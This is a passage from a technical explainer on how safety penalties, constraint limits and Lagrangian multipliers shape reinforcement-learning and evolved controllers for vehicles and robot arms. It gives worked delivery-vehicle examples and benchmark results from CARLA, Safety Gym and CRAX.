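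The second penalty uses a desired gap based on a worst case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car driven by the learned controller speeds up for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. If both are travelling at 4 metres per second, the desired gap is about 4.7 metres. For crossing traffic, the penalty instead depends on the estimated time to collision, starting when this falls below 7 seconds and reaching its maximum at 0.7 seconds.

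They compared the full reward with two reduced versions of it, using the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training. The first left out driving style, comfort and risk. The second left out only risk. They tested the cars in the CARLA simulator, at three intersections that the cars had not trained on, with traffic at 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum:

| Outcome | Traffic | Rules and progress only | Everything except risk | Full reward |
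|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 50% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| | 75% | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% |
| | 100% | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Left the road | 50% | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| | 75% | 17.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| | 100% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Arrived | 50% | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| | 75% | 26.6% | 45.5% | 60.6% |
| | 100% | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

The 21% reduction in collisions mentioned earlier matches the average fall in percentage points between the last two columns. In relative terms, collisions fell by about 42%. But if leaving the road also counts as a failure, the share of runs that ended in failure fell by only 11.5 points on average, a little over half as much.

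The penalty for leaving the road is larger than the penalty for a collision at the target speed, so the end-of-run penalties don't explain why the car left the road more often. The risk term may be responsible, because it pushes the car away from other vehicles and only a weak penalty for straying from the lane centre counteracts it. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the extra departures from the road as a necessary trade-off.

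With the full reward, 0.0% of runs timed out at every traffic level, so the risk term did not lead the cars to stop. Arriving is worth 25 or 50 points and the risk term subtracts at most 1 point per step, so a short, close pass is usually worthwhile. The best controller still collided in about one run in five in the lightest traffic.

### A buffer around unseen pillars

Hao's robot arm had a harder problem because it could not see the pillars. They stood in nearly the same places in every run, so the arm could learn their positions from its rewards, but not their thickness. Hao trained it with pillars of 3 cm radius and tested it with radii of up to 5.5 cm.

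The proximity penalty for each pillar is

1.5 × ((8 − d)/8)²

where d is the distance in centimetres from the arm's tip to the pillar's surface. The penalty starts at 8 cm, reaches 0.375 points per step at 4 cm and is 1.5 at the surface and inside the pillar. A collision costs another 0.2 points per step. Despite the name "potential field", this is an ordinary penalty and not potential-based shaping. Hao intended it to change which path is best.

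Hao compared the full reward with one that lacked the proximity term, and then tried making collisions more expensive instead. The last three columns give the share of runs in which the arm reached its goal without touching a pillar:

| Proximity term | Collision penalty per step | Closest approach in training conditions | 3 cm pillars | 4 cm | 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.2 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
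| No | 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| No | 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| No | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |

The first two rows average 30 training runs each and the others 10. (The second to fourth rows also lack a penalty for rising above the pillars, but removing the proximity term alone had much the same effect.)

Because the arm can't see the pillars, it follows the same path however thick they are. Increasing their radius by 25 mm narrows the gap by 25 mm, so an arm with a 48 mm buffer still clears them but one with a 10 mm buffer hits them. Raising the collision penalty 50-fold widened the gap in some training runs, but only 2 of the 10 runs succeeded more than half the time with the thickest pillars, compared with all 30 runs that used the proximity term. A collision penalty is the same at 1 mm from the surface as at 50 mm, so it does little to make the arm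 keep further away than it must. Potential-based shaping could not have created the buffer, since it leaves the best path unchanged.

Hao let runs continue after a collision because the controller without the proximity term failed to learn when collisions ended the run, and that failure would have hidden the term's effect on safety. However, controllers could then pass through pillars with little penalty during training, which probably made the one without the term look worse than it would have with solid pillars.

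The buffer lengthened the arm's path by about 19%, and its width depended on the weight of the proximity penalty. When Hao halved the weight, the arm came within 25 mm of the pillars and collided in 43% of the runs that used the thickest pillars. Doubling the original weight nearly eliminated collisions, but in 3 of 10 training runs the arm never learned to reach the goal. This resembles the slow pass in the van example, where too large a proximity penalty outweighs the reward for doing the job.

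The proximity term also helped when the arm could observe the pillars. Without the term, the arm still collided in 13.5% of runs at the training size. Two other learning algorithms gave similar results. A hand-written planner that knew each pillar's position and size never collided and succeeded 90% of the time at every size, but its paths were more than twice as long. Hao did not try training with pillars of different sizes, which might have produced a buffer without any proximity term.

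### Learned danger estimates

Distance is a poor sign of danger in some tasks, so researchers have also trained networks to recognise danger. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, wanted to stop controllers from forgetting past accidents. Their controller was a deep Q-network, which estimates the return from each action and learns from a store of recent experience. As it improves, accidents become rare and drop out of the store. Nothing then keeps its estimates low near the hazard, so it may drift back and crash again, however large the collision penalty.

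Their method, called intrinsic fear, adds a second network:

1. After each accident, the program saves the last few states before it as dangerous. The number of states is the "fear radius".
2. It saves states from further back as safe.
3. It trains the second network to tell the two groups apart, using equal numbers from each.
4. When it updates the controller, it subtracts λ × F(next state), where F is the second network's output, between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight that rises gradually to its full value.

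The program never discards its dangerous examples, which is practical because accidents are rare. In simple test problems, the controller learned to avoid accidents indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, where Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as an accident, the controller scored higher and had fewer accidents.

They found that the fear radius has to be large enough for the controller to correct itself. If the radius is too small, the penalty appears only once an accident is unavoidable.

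Because half of the training examples are dangerous, F also overstates the true risk. If only 1% of the states a controller visits are dangerous, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1%. A designer therefore can't choose λ as though it were the price of an accident. (This follows from the training method and is not a finding of the paper.)

Intrinsic fear isn't potential-based, so it can change which controller is best. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the lost reward when the danger network is accurate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best controller spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, the penalty lowers average reward per step by at most λε. With λ = 1 and ε = 1%, the limit is 0.01. If the task requires spending a fifth of the time in dangerous states, the limit rises to 0.2, a large share of the available reward.

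Later work has tried to remove the need for accidents during training. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues show a network a few short image sequences that lead to danger. The network compares the controller's latest views with these examples and penalises close matches. The researchers tested this in a simulated pavement task where a fatal mistake ends the run without any penalty, and report that the controller learned to avoid such mistakes. Changing how easily the fear signal activates produced behaviour that they compare to anxiety disorders.

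Sanchez and colleagues criticise earlier methods that store a single dangerous image, because the controller then avoids everything that resembles it. A car trained this way might stay away from all other vehicles, even though it needs to drive among them. The learned penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoids this problem because it applies only when an accident happens, but it therefore also gives no earlier warning.

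### A real cost or a hint

To decide how to use a proximity term, a designer can compare two runs that finish the same job in the same time without an accident, one of which passed closer to an obstacle. If the closer run is worse in itself, the term measures a real harm. For example, a vehicle that passes close to pedestrians may frighten them even if it never touches anyone. The penalty for that harm should stay in the score permanently, and the designer has to choose its weight. In the van example, the slow pass loses 10 points for closeness, the same as the expected penalty for a 10% chance of a collision. A designer who finds that excessive should lower the weight.

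If the two runs are equally good, the danger penalty serves only to guide learning. The designer can then put it in potential-based form or fade it out during training. Either way, the designer should compare the finished controllers on task reward and the rate of each kind of accident, leaving the penalty out.

The comparison has to cover the conditions the machine will meet in use. Among pillars 3 cm thick, a path that clears them by 1 cm is as safe as one that clears them by 5 cm, and it is shorter. In a workshop where the pillars might be 5 cm thick, the path with the 1 cm gap could cause a collision. The proximity term therefore represents a real risk that the training simulator left out.

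## Safety limits in place of fixed penalties

A designer who sets a fixed penalty for each accident learns the accident rate only after training. The designer can instead set a limit on acceptable harm, and the training program then searches for a penalty that keeps the controller within that limit.

### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward. The constrained version adds a second number at each step, the cost, which measures harm, and a limit d on its expected total. The task is then to

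**maximise R subject to H ≤ d**

where R is the expected task return and H is the expected total cost of a run. If a collision ends the run and costs 1, and everything else costs 0, H is the collision probability p.

Suppose the delivery vehicle may collide in at most 1% of its runs. The parked and careful vehicles are within this limit, and the careful one delivers more, with 8 parcels. But it collides in only 0.5% of its runs, so half of the permitted risk goes unused. The designer can use the rest by picking a controller at random before each run, the fast one with probability q and the careful one otherwise. The collision probability is then 0.5% + 4.5% × q, which reaches 1% when q is 1/9, or about 11%. This mixture delivers 8.2 parcels per run. (Whether anyone would want a vehicle that drives fast on one run in nine is another matter.)

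### From a limit to a price

To solve the problem, a training program combines the return and the limit into one formula, the Lagrangian:

**L = R − λ × (p − d)**

Suppose an opponent sees the controller and then picks a non-negative multiplier λ to make L as low as possible. If p is above the limit, the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. If p is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = R. The best controller against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those within the limit, which solves the constrained problem.

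For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every controller, so L ranks controllers exactly as R − λp does. The multiplier is a penalty that the program adjusts. In the example it has to make the fast and careful vehicles tie, because otherwise the program would use only one of them. They tie at 2/0.045, or about 44, the same boundary as before. Other limits give other prices:

| Limit on collisions | Best mixture | Parcels per run | Multiplier |
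|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% careful, 80% parked | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 11% fast, 89% careful | 8.2 | 44 |
| 3% | 56% fast, 44% careful | 9.1 | 44 |
| 6% | Always fast | 10 | 0 |

The multiplier is also the rate at which deliveries increase as the limit is loosened. Raising the limit by 0.1 percentage points adds 1.6 parcels per run if the limit starts at 0.1%, but only 0.044 if it starts at 1%.

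### One update of controller and multiplier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this approach as often the most practical way to train a controller under a limit. The program alternates between small changes to the controller and small changes to the multiplier. In the version that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use as their starting point, one update goes as follows:

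1. The program runs the current controller for a batch of episodes and records rewards and costs separately.
2. It averages the total cost per episode and subtracts the limit.
3. It multiplies the difference by a step size, K, and adds the result to λ. If λ would fall below zero, it becomes zero.
4. One network estimates how each action affects future reward, and another estimates how it affects future cost.
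5. The program makes an action more likely if its effect on reward outweighs λ times its effect on cost, and less likely otherwise. It divides the whole adjustment by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't cause a violent change.

Stooke and colleagues keep the two networks separate because λ can change quickly, and a single network trained on the combined score would soon be out of date.

Suppose that K is 100, λ starts at 0 and, for simplicity, the program switches at once to whichever delivery vehicle scores best. At first that is the fast vehicle, whose collision rate is 4 percentage points above the limit, so each update adds 4 to λ. After 12 updates λ is 48 and the careful vehicle scores best. Its collision rate is half a point below the limit, so each update subtracts 0.5 from λ. After eight more updates λ is 44 and the fast vehicle scores best again, so the next update returns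 λ to 48.

From then on the program uses the fast vehicle in one update out of nine, which matches the 11% in the best mixture. The average over these updates meets the limit exactly. But the designer will deploy the controller from the final update, which is either five times as dangerous as the limit allows or safer than it needs to be.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case in which the controller stays fixed and the program solves for λ exactly. In that case, λ jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the cost passes the limit. Updating λ in small steps avoids this jump, but λ and the controller can still oscillate as each adjusts to the other.

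### When a fixed penalty would do as well

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for using limits throughout deep learning, shows that a designer who knew the right multiplier could use it as a fixed penalty if the problem were convex. Convex roughly means that any compromise between two solutions is at least as good as the average of the two. Neural-network training is rarely convex, so even the right multiplier may not work as a fixed penalty.

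In the delivery vehicle example, the fast vehicle scores higher when the penalty C is slightly below 44, and the careful one scores higher when C is slightly above it, so a tiny change in C changes the collision rate tenfold. When C is exactly 44, every mixture of the two has the same score, so the penalty does not favour the mixture with a 1% collision rate.

A fifth, "brisk" controller delivers 8.1 parcels and collides in exactly 1% of its runs. If the designer refuses to pick controllers at random, it is the best choice within the limit. No fixed penalty ranks it first, however, because it beats the careful vehicle only when C is below 20 and the fast one only when C is above 47.5. A fixed penalty can pick out a controller only if no mixture of others beats it, and a mixture of the careful and fast vehicles delivers 8.2 parcels at the same risk as the brisk one. If the brisk controller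 delivered 8.5 parcels, it would beat that mixture, and any penalty between 37.5 and 100 would select it.

Ramirez and colleagues give a purely mathematical example in which every fixed penalty produces a solution that either ignores the limit or gives up all the available benefit. An adjustable multiplier found the right answer at every limit they tried, provided they damped its movements enough. In their second example, at least half of a network's weights had to be set to zero. Finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a method built for limits needed one. Neither example involves a controller, but researchers usually choose collision penalties by the same kind of trial and error.

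### Checking the limit before each update

The multiplier responds to harm after it happens, whereas constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, tries to predict it. As *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) explains, each CPO update solves a small optimisation problem to find the change to the controller that most raises expected return while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the new controller close to the old one. The two must be close because the predictions rely on data from the old controller.

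Suppose the vehicle collides in 0.9% of its runs, and a possible change would add 0.5 parcels but raise the collision rate by 0.3 percentage points. With a multiplier of 44, the change is worth 0.5 − 0.13 = 0.37 points, so the program would make it. The program would then exceed the limit, and only afterwards raise the multiplier. CPO would predict a collision rate of 1.2% before making the change, and would shrink the change to about a third or find a different one.

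According to Stooke and colleagues, CPO guarantees that every update will nearly satisfy the limit, but in practice each update needs a time-consuming search for an acceptable step. They add that in the original Safety Gym comparison by Ray and colleagues, plain multipliers did at least as well as CPO.

### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues instead changed how the multiplier moves. The standard rule only accumulates past excesses. After a long period of violations, λ is still high when the controller has become safe, and after a long safe period, it is still low when violations begin again. Control engineers know this pattern from badly tuned integral controllers, and their usual remedy is to add two more terms:

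**λ = K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost**

If the total is negative, λ is set to zero. The first term reacts at once to a violation and disappears when the violation ends. The last term raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the limit, and does nothing when the cost falls.

The standard rule overshot or oscillated in most of the Safety Gym tasks tested. In one task, a four-legged robot with 12 joints had to press buttons while avoiding hazards. Adding the first term damped the oscillations at four different safety limits. Speeding up the standard rule also removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robot received less reward. The last term prevented the initial overshoot.

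Later evidence for this is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the feedback rule and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning, and *CSPO* (2026) points out that the rule has more settings to tune. Researchers still use it, for example in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026). *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends it into a more general rule that also estimates and cancels disturbances, but this version has so far been tested only in simulation.

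Yu and colleagues replace the jump in the multiplier with a gradual rise that can begin before the controller reaches the limit. Their rule adds the average cost to a second average that gives more weight to high-scoring runs, and starts penalising when the sum passes the limit. If every run had the same cost, the penalty would begin when that cost passed half the limit. They tested the rule on HASARD, a set of tasks in a first-person video game. Their controller scored higher than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the limits.

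### What the benchmarks show

Most tests of these methods follow the design of Safety Gym. A simulated robot moves around an arena towards a goal, and a new goal appears each time it succeeds. Touching a hazard adds to the recorded harm but does not necessarily slow the robot down. Because a collision does not end the 1,000-step episode early, researchers can measure reward and harm separately.

In *CRAX*, a more recent benchmark that allows a broader comparison, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with an average cost limit of 25 per episode. They ran each method ten times in each of these 24 settings. For each method, the table gives the number of settings in which it ended below the limit, its highest average cost in any setting, and its return on the easiest level of two tasks, with the cost in brackets. In one, a robot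 pushes a block to a goal among hazards, and in the other, a humanoid runs under a speed limit.

| Method | Settings within the limit | Highest cost | Pushing a block | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 3 | 1,244.7 | 64.5 (227.7) | 5,376 (1,153.0) |
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 418.0 | 26.9 (150.8) | 2,221 (1.0) |
| Multiplier | 23 | 25.3 | 26.6 (17.6) | 2,443 (12.0) |
| Multiplier with feedback terms | 19 | 26.5 | 17.2 (19.9) | 2,416 (14.3) |
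| P3O | 17 | 29.0 | 47.7 (26.7) | 1,626 (19.3) |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 32.5 | 64.3 (24.4) | 228 (3.1) |
| CRPO | 14 | 36.3 | 17.3 (25.0) | 2,824 (29.0) |

P3O raises its penalty whenever the cost is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. FOCOPS, like CPO, restricts how far each update can move the controller. CRPO improves the reward when the cost is within the limit and reduces the cost when it is not. Tomilin and colleagues did not test CPO.

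The fixed penalty subtracted one point per unit of cost in every task. This was far too small for pushing the block, where the cost was six times the limit, and larger than necessary for running, where the robot used almost none of its allowance. The feedback version missed the limit in five settings, but by no more than 1.5 points each time. These results are strong evidence that one penalty doesn't transfer between tasks. Tomilin and colleagues did not tune the fixed penalty, so the results are not evidence against a penalty tuned for a single task.

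The differences in return are less reliable. FOCOPS's return was more than twice the multiplier's on the pushing task, but a separate test reversed that order. In that test, Tomilin and colleagues reduced how far a single update could change the controller, a setting unrelated to safety. The multiplier's return rose from 25 to 81 at almost the same cost, compared with 50 for FOCOPS.

They also trained the multiplier version with limits of 15 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return much more than raising it to 35 increased it. The delivery vehicle's trade-off has the same shape, with the last reductions in risk causing the largest drop in parcels delivered.

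### Strict priority orderings

Below the limit, a controller can still trade safety for reward. The careful vehicle could double its collision rate to deliver a fraction of a parcel more and stay within the 1% limit. A strict priority ordering, called a lexicographic ordering, prevents this by comparing controllers on harm first and using task return only to break ties. Nangue Tasse and colleagues similarly put minimising the probability of failure ahead of any task reward.

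Taken literally, this ranking has the drawback already described for the Minmax penalty, since any reduction in risk outweighs any number of deliveries. Measured collision rates are also rarely equal, so chance differences between them would often decide the ranking, and deliveries would hardly matter.

Most of this goes away if the designer treats every rate below a threshold as a tie. With a threshold of 1%, the parked and careful vehicles tie on safety, and the careful one wins on deliveries. The ordering is now close to a safety limit, but when no controller can meet the threshold, it still selects the least harmful one, while the constrained problem has no solution. Orderings can also rank several harms, such as injuries first, then property damage, then late parcels, without anyone having to decide how many scratched cars equal one injury.

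CRPO follows a similar principle during training, because it never trades off reward against cost in the same step. However, it exceeded the limit in ten of the 24 settings.

Setting an ordinary limit to zero is not a good substitute. The measured cost can then never fall below the limit, so each accident raises the multiplier and nothing lowers it. If some accidents are unavoidable, the multiplier keeps growing throughout training. The comparison by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, described earlier, used a limit of zero.

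### Bad runs behind a good average

A limit on the average does not restrict any single run. A controller can have an average cost of 25 because every run costs 25, or because 99 runs cost nothing and one costs 2,500. *Saute RL* reports the spread of costs during training on a Safety Gym task in which a car drives to a goal:

| Method | Return | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of runs | Cost exceeded in 1% of runs |
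|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Multiplier | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Multiplier with feedback terms | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The three methods that limit the average lowered the average but hardly affected the worst runs, which were sometimes worse than with no safety term. The unconstrained car would already have met the common limit of 25.

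Sauté applies the safety limit to each run separately by adding the remaining safety allowance to what the controller observes. Suppose a delivery vehicle may have at most three minor bumps per run and comes to a narrow alley. Entering the alley is worth the risk if the vehicle has had no bumps on that run, but not if it has had three. A controller with no record of earlier bumps has to treat both cases the same way.

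Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, include a running total of harm in the state and leave the score unchanged while that total stays within a limit. If the total passes the limit, they subtract λ times all of the harm, including the part below the limit. They prove that a large enough λ keeps the chance of exceeding the limit as low as the designer wants.

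The proof is short. Let A be the highest return without any limit, B the highest return of a controller that never exceeds it, and m the limit. The best controller under the new score must score at least B, and its task return is at most A, so its average penalty can't be more than A − B. Every run over the limit incurs a penalty of at least λm. The probability of exceeding the limit is therefore at most

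**(A − B) / (λ × m)**

If A is 10 parcels, B is 8 parcels and the vehicle is allowed three bumps per run, setting λ = 67 keeps the share of runs that exceed this limit to 1% or less.

The guarantee applies to the best controller, which training may not find. In the CRAX comparison, Sauté met even the average limit in only 6 of the 24 settings, and its cost reached 481. Its results depended heavily on two of its own parameters, which Tomilin and colleagues varied on three tasks. A penalty of 1 for exceeding the allowance let the cost rise to 94 on one task. A penalty of 20 kept the cost below 13 on all three but made every return negative. A per-run limit enforced by a fixed penalty therefore has the same problem as any other fixed penalty.

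Limits on each run also make little difference to accidents that end the run. The collision count is always zero while the vehicle is still moving, so tracking it adds no useful information, and the only limit stricter than one collision is zero. Per-run limits are better suited to harm that accumulates, such as wear, minor contact or time spent close to people. A limit can also apply at every step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is a poor way to enforce such a limit, because it gives violations the same weight in every state.

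### Harm during training

The multiplier usually starts at zero, so the controller is not penalised for harm at first. Accidents during this period damage nothing in a simulator, but on a real machine they may matter more than the finished controller's record. In CRAX, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit while learning to run, although most of them met it by the end. P3O's average excess on that task was larger than the limit itself. On the easiest level, adding the feedback terms to the ordinary multiplier reduced the excess on every task where either version exceeded the limit.

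Raising the multiplier λ faster shortens the dangerous period but can bring back the inaction trap. The novice delivery vehicle collides in half its runs, so parking becomes the better choice once λ passes 4. One update with K = 100 raises λ to 49, whereas K = 1 gives the novice eight updates to improve before λ passes 4. Unlike a fixed penalty, the multiplier falls again while the vehicle is parked, but with K = 100 it takes about 45 updates to return to 4, and the vehicle learns nothing about driving in the meantime.

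Something similar may have happened on the hardest level of a CRAX task in which a six-legged robot has to walk without using four of its feet. The multiplier version ended with a return of 0.0 and a cost of 1.4, far below the limit of 25. P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO did no better. A program that ignored costs earned a return of 15.6. The robots could also have failed because walking on two feet is hard.

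One remedy is to start from a controller that already does the job, which Tomilin and colleagues tried by training without a limit first. This helped a two-legged robot place its feet between hazards, where training from scratch had produced overcautious controllers. On a robot-arm task, however, every method except FOCOPS then exceeded the limit, apparently because the arm's earlier unsafe behaviour persisted. A program can also train on predicted accidents instead of real ones, as Thomas and colleagues did with their calculated penalty. Four established safety methods failed more often than theirs in their tests, and three of those four adjust a multiplier.

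### Choosing the measure and the limit

Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, and that researchers typically set limits so loose that violations remain unacceptably frequent. For example, CRAX applies the usual limit of 25 to contact with hazards, steps above a speed limit and feet touching the floor, though there is no reason to think that 25 units of each are equally bad.

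Ramirez and colleagues reply that a limit at least has the same units as the requirement. Anyone can check whether a vehicle collides in more than 1% of its runs, and anyone can see that raising the limit to 2% allows more collisions. Lowering a penalty from 44 to 40 also relaxes safety, but it can be mistaken for routine tuning. They don't claim that limits suit every problem, and they accept that a controller may meet a limit in training and exceed it in new conditions.

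However, a limit does not show how many parcels the delivery vehicle gives up to avoid one more collision. Tightening the limit from 0.6% to 0.4% raises this figure, the multiplier, from 44 parcels per collision to 1,600, because the program can now meet the limit only by leaving the vehicle parked on a fifth of its runs. A designer who looks only at the collision rate could easily miss this, but the training program calculates the multiplier anyway, so the designer can check it after training and decide whether the last 0.2 percentage points were worth the lost deliveries.

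## Penalties in evolutionary selection

Many evolutionary methods use fitness only to rank whole controllers, so a larger penalty affects selection only if it changes the ranking. In tournament selection, for instance, the candidate with the highest fitness becomes a parent whether it leads by one point or by a thousand.

### When a larger penalty changes nothing

Suppose each candidate runs in a single scenario and earns between 0 and 10 points for the task. With any crash penalty above 10, every candidate that crashes ranks below every candidate that doesn't. The penalty doesn't affect the order among the crashed candidates, because they all lose the same amount. Raising it from 20 to 2,000 therefore leaves the whole ranking unchanged.

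Averaging over several scenarios changes this, because a candidate can crash in some and not in others. Suppose one candidate earns 10 points in each of ten scenarios but crashes in one of them, while another earns 8 points in each and never crashes. The first has a fitness of 10 − C/10 and the second a fitness of 8, so the first ranks higher only if C is below 20. In general, the order of two candidates changes at

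**C = lead in average task reward × number of scenarios / extra crashes**

The evolved drone controllers trained on 50 scenarios. With that many, one crash would cancel the same two-point lead only if the penalty were 100. The penalty is no weaker, because one crash in 50 scenarios is a lower crash rate than one in ten.

The next table adds two more candidates and gives each one's rank at four penalties:

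| Candidate | Average task reward | Crashes in ten scenarios | C = 10 | C = 30 | C = 200 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 1 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Careful | 8 | 0 | 2nd | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Clumsy | 5 | 4 | 3rd | 4th | 4th | 4th |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |

When the penalty is above 100, one extra crash outweighs the largest possible difference in task reward. Candidates are then ranked by number of crashes, with task reward breaking ties, and raising the penalty further doesn't change the ranking. The earlier bound for worlds with chance is also 100. It is the range of returns divided by the smallest difference in risk, and the smallest difference measurable with ten scenarios is one crash in ten.

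Once the candidates' ranking stops changing, a larger penalty therefore does no further damage, but the population can still get trapped in inaction. At C = 200, the parked candidate outranks the bold one. If the careful candidate hasn't appeared yet, the parked one ranks first, and its offspring will soon fill the population.

Some evolutionary methods use the size of the score, for example by choosing parents with a probability proportional to fitness, or by weighting each alteration by its return, as in the evolution strategy described at the start. One very large penalty can then dominate a generation, unless the program first converts the returns to ranks. *Constrained evolutionary optimization* argues more generally that applying different penalty methods is equivalent to using different selection schemes.

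### Eight penalties for a parking robot

In *On the Tradeoff Between Hardware Protection and Optimization Success*, Wahby and Hamann measured the effect of penalty size. They evolved controllers to reverse a small Lego car with four distance sensors into a parking slot. They used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with very simple neural networks, changes their weights, and adds neurons and connections. The fitness function penalised the car's distance from the ideal position, any stops on the way, and crashes. Hitting a wall also ended the run.

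One simulation study of evolved parking controllers tested eight crash penalties from 0 to 3, running the evolution 50 times for each. Each run had 30 candidates over 60 generations, or 1,800 trial drives. As the penalty rose to 1, collisions fell steadily and the best controllers still parked well. Above 1, the best controllers became noticeably worse. Even with the penalties that preserved good parking, there were more than 400 collisions per run.

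A parking robot has to drive close to walls, so the candidates that nearly park correctly are also the ones likely to touch something. With a large collision penalty, a candidate that clips the wall at the end of a good manoeuvre ranks below one that never gets near the slot, although the first would probably make the better parent.

(As printed, the fitness is the square of 6 minus the error. A car that never moved would have an error of at least 15 and thus a fitness of at least 81, compared with 36 for a perfect drive. The best simulated controllers scored about 20 or less, so the program presumably handled this case differently.)

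Wahby and Hamann then evolved controllers on the real car, with penalties of 0.4 for two reversing tasks and 1 for a harder task in which the car first drove forwards. The car collided in 54%, 59% and 48% of its trial drives. The penalty was slow to protect the hardware because selection can't remove a dangerous candidate until it has crashed. The first generation also consists of random controllers, and these runs lasted only five or ten generations.

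### Five ways to rank unsafe candidates

Coello Coello's *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms* surveys ways to handle candidates that break a rule in evolutionary design, from simple penalties to methods modelled on immune systems, culture and ant colonies. Five approaches show the main choices for a controller. Here a candidate is safe if it doesn't crash in any of its scenarios, and its violation is the number of times it crashes.

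The methods differ most when the whole first generation is unsafe. Suppose that the two most promising candidates are a busy one, with an average task reward of 3 and nine crashes in ten scenarios, and a gentler one, with a reward of 1 and six crashes:

| Method | Which candidate ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Subtracting a penalty | The busy one if C is below 6.7, otherwise the gentler one |
| Discarding unsafe candidates | Neither, because the program discards both |
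| Deb's feasibility rules | The gentler one |
| Stochastic ranking | Either, partly by chance |
| Separate objectives | Neither, so both can survive |

**Subtracting a penalty** requires the designer to find a suitable size for it. *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998) illustrates the difficulty with a welded beam that has to be as cheap as possible while meeting five limits on strength and dimensions. Deb ran a genetic algorithm 50 times for each of several penalty weights. With a weight of 1, 13 runs evaluated about 40,000 designs each without finding one within the limits. With large weights, every run found one, but most ended with a beam that cost over 50% more than the best known. The first acceptable design had such an advantage that its descendants took over the population before anything better appeared. The same could happen in a population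 of untrained vehicles, where the first to avoid crashing may be one that barely moves.

If each candidate runs in only one scenario and all of them crash, a fixed penalty lowers every score equally, so selection depends on task reward alone. This can be useful at first, since a vehicle that delivers two parcels before it crashes has learned more than one that delivers none.

**Discarding** unsafe candidates is the simplest method. *Constraint-Handling* (2013), a set of university lecture slides, describes a version called the death penalty, in which the program rejects each unacceptable candidate and generates another until it finds an acceptable one. A program can often check a beam design with a quick calculation, but it has to run a controller to find out whether it crashes. If one random network in 10,000 drives safely, filling a population of 200 would take about two million trial runs,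 and many of the accepted networks would probably avoid crashing only because they don't move.

**Deb's rules** compare two candidates at a time:

1. A safe candidate beats an unsafe one.
2. Between two safe candidates, the one with the higher task reward wins.
3. Between two unsafe candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The program never weighs task reward against violation, so it needs no penalty weight. Deb turns the rules into a single score by giving an unsafe candidate the score of the worst safe one, then worsening it by the size of the violation. When no candidate is safe, the score depends only on the violation.

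The measure of violation therefore matters a great deal at the start. If there is only one scenario and the measure records only whether a candidate crashed, the whole first generation ties and the program picks parents at random. Measuring speed at impact or time left in the run would separate the candidates. If there are several kinds of harm, the designer still has to put them on a common scale, which brings back some of the weighting the rules were meant to avoid.

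Deb reports finding better solutions than earlier studies did on nine test problems, including the beam. But he also added a technique to keep the acceptable candidates different from one another, because otherwise the first one could still take over the population. None of the nine problems involved a controller.

In *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms*, Venkatraman and Yen (2005) split the search into two phases. The first ignores the objective and only reduces constraint violations until the program finds an acceptable candidate. This gives the search a clear direction even if the first generation is unsafe, but the easiest way for a vehicle to avoid crashes is to stop moving. The designer could prevent that by requiring a minimum amount of work, such as one delivery per run.

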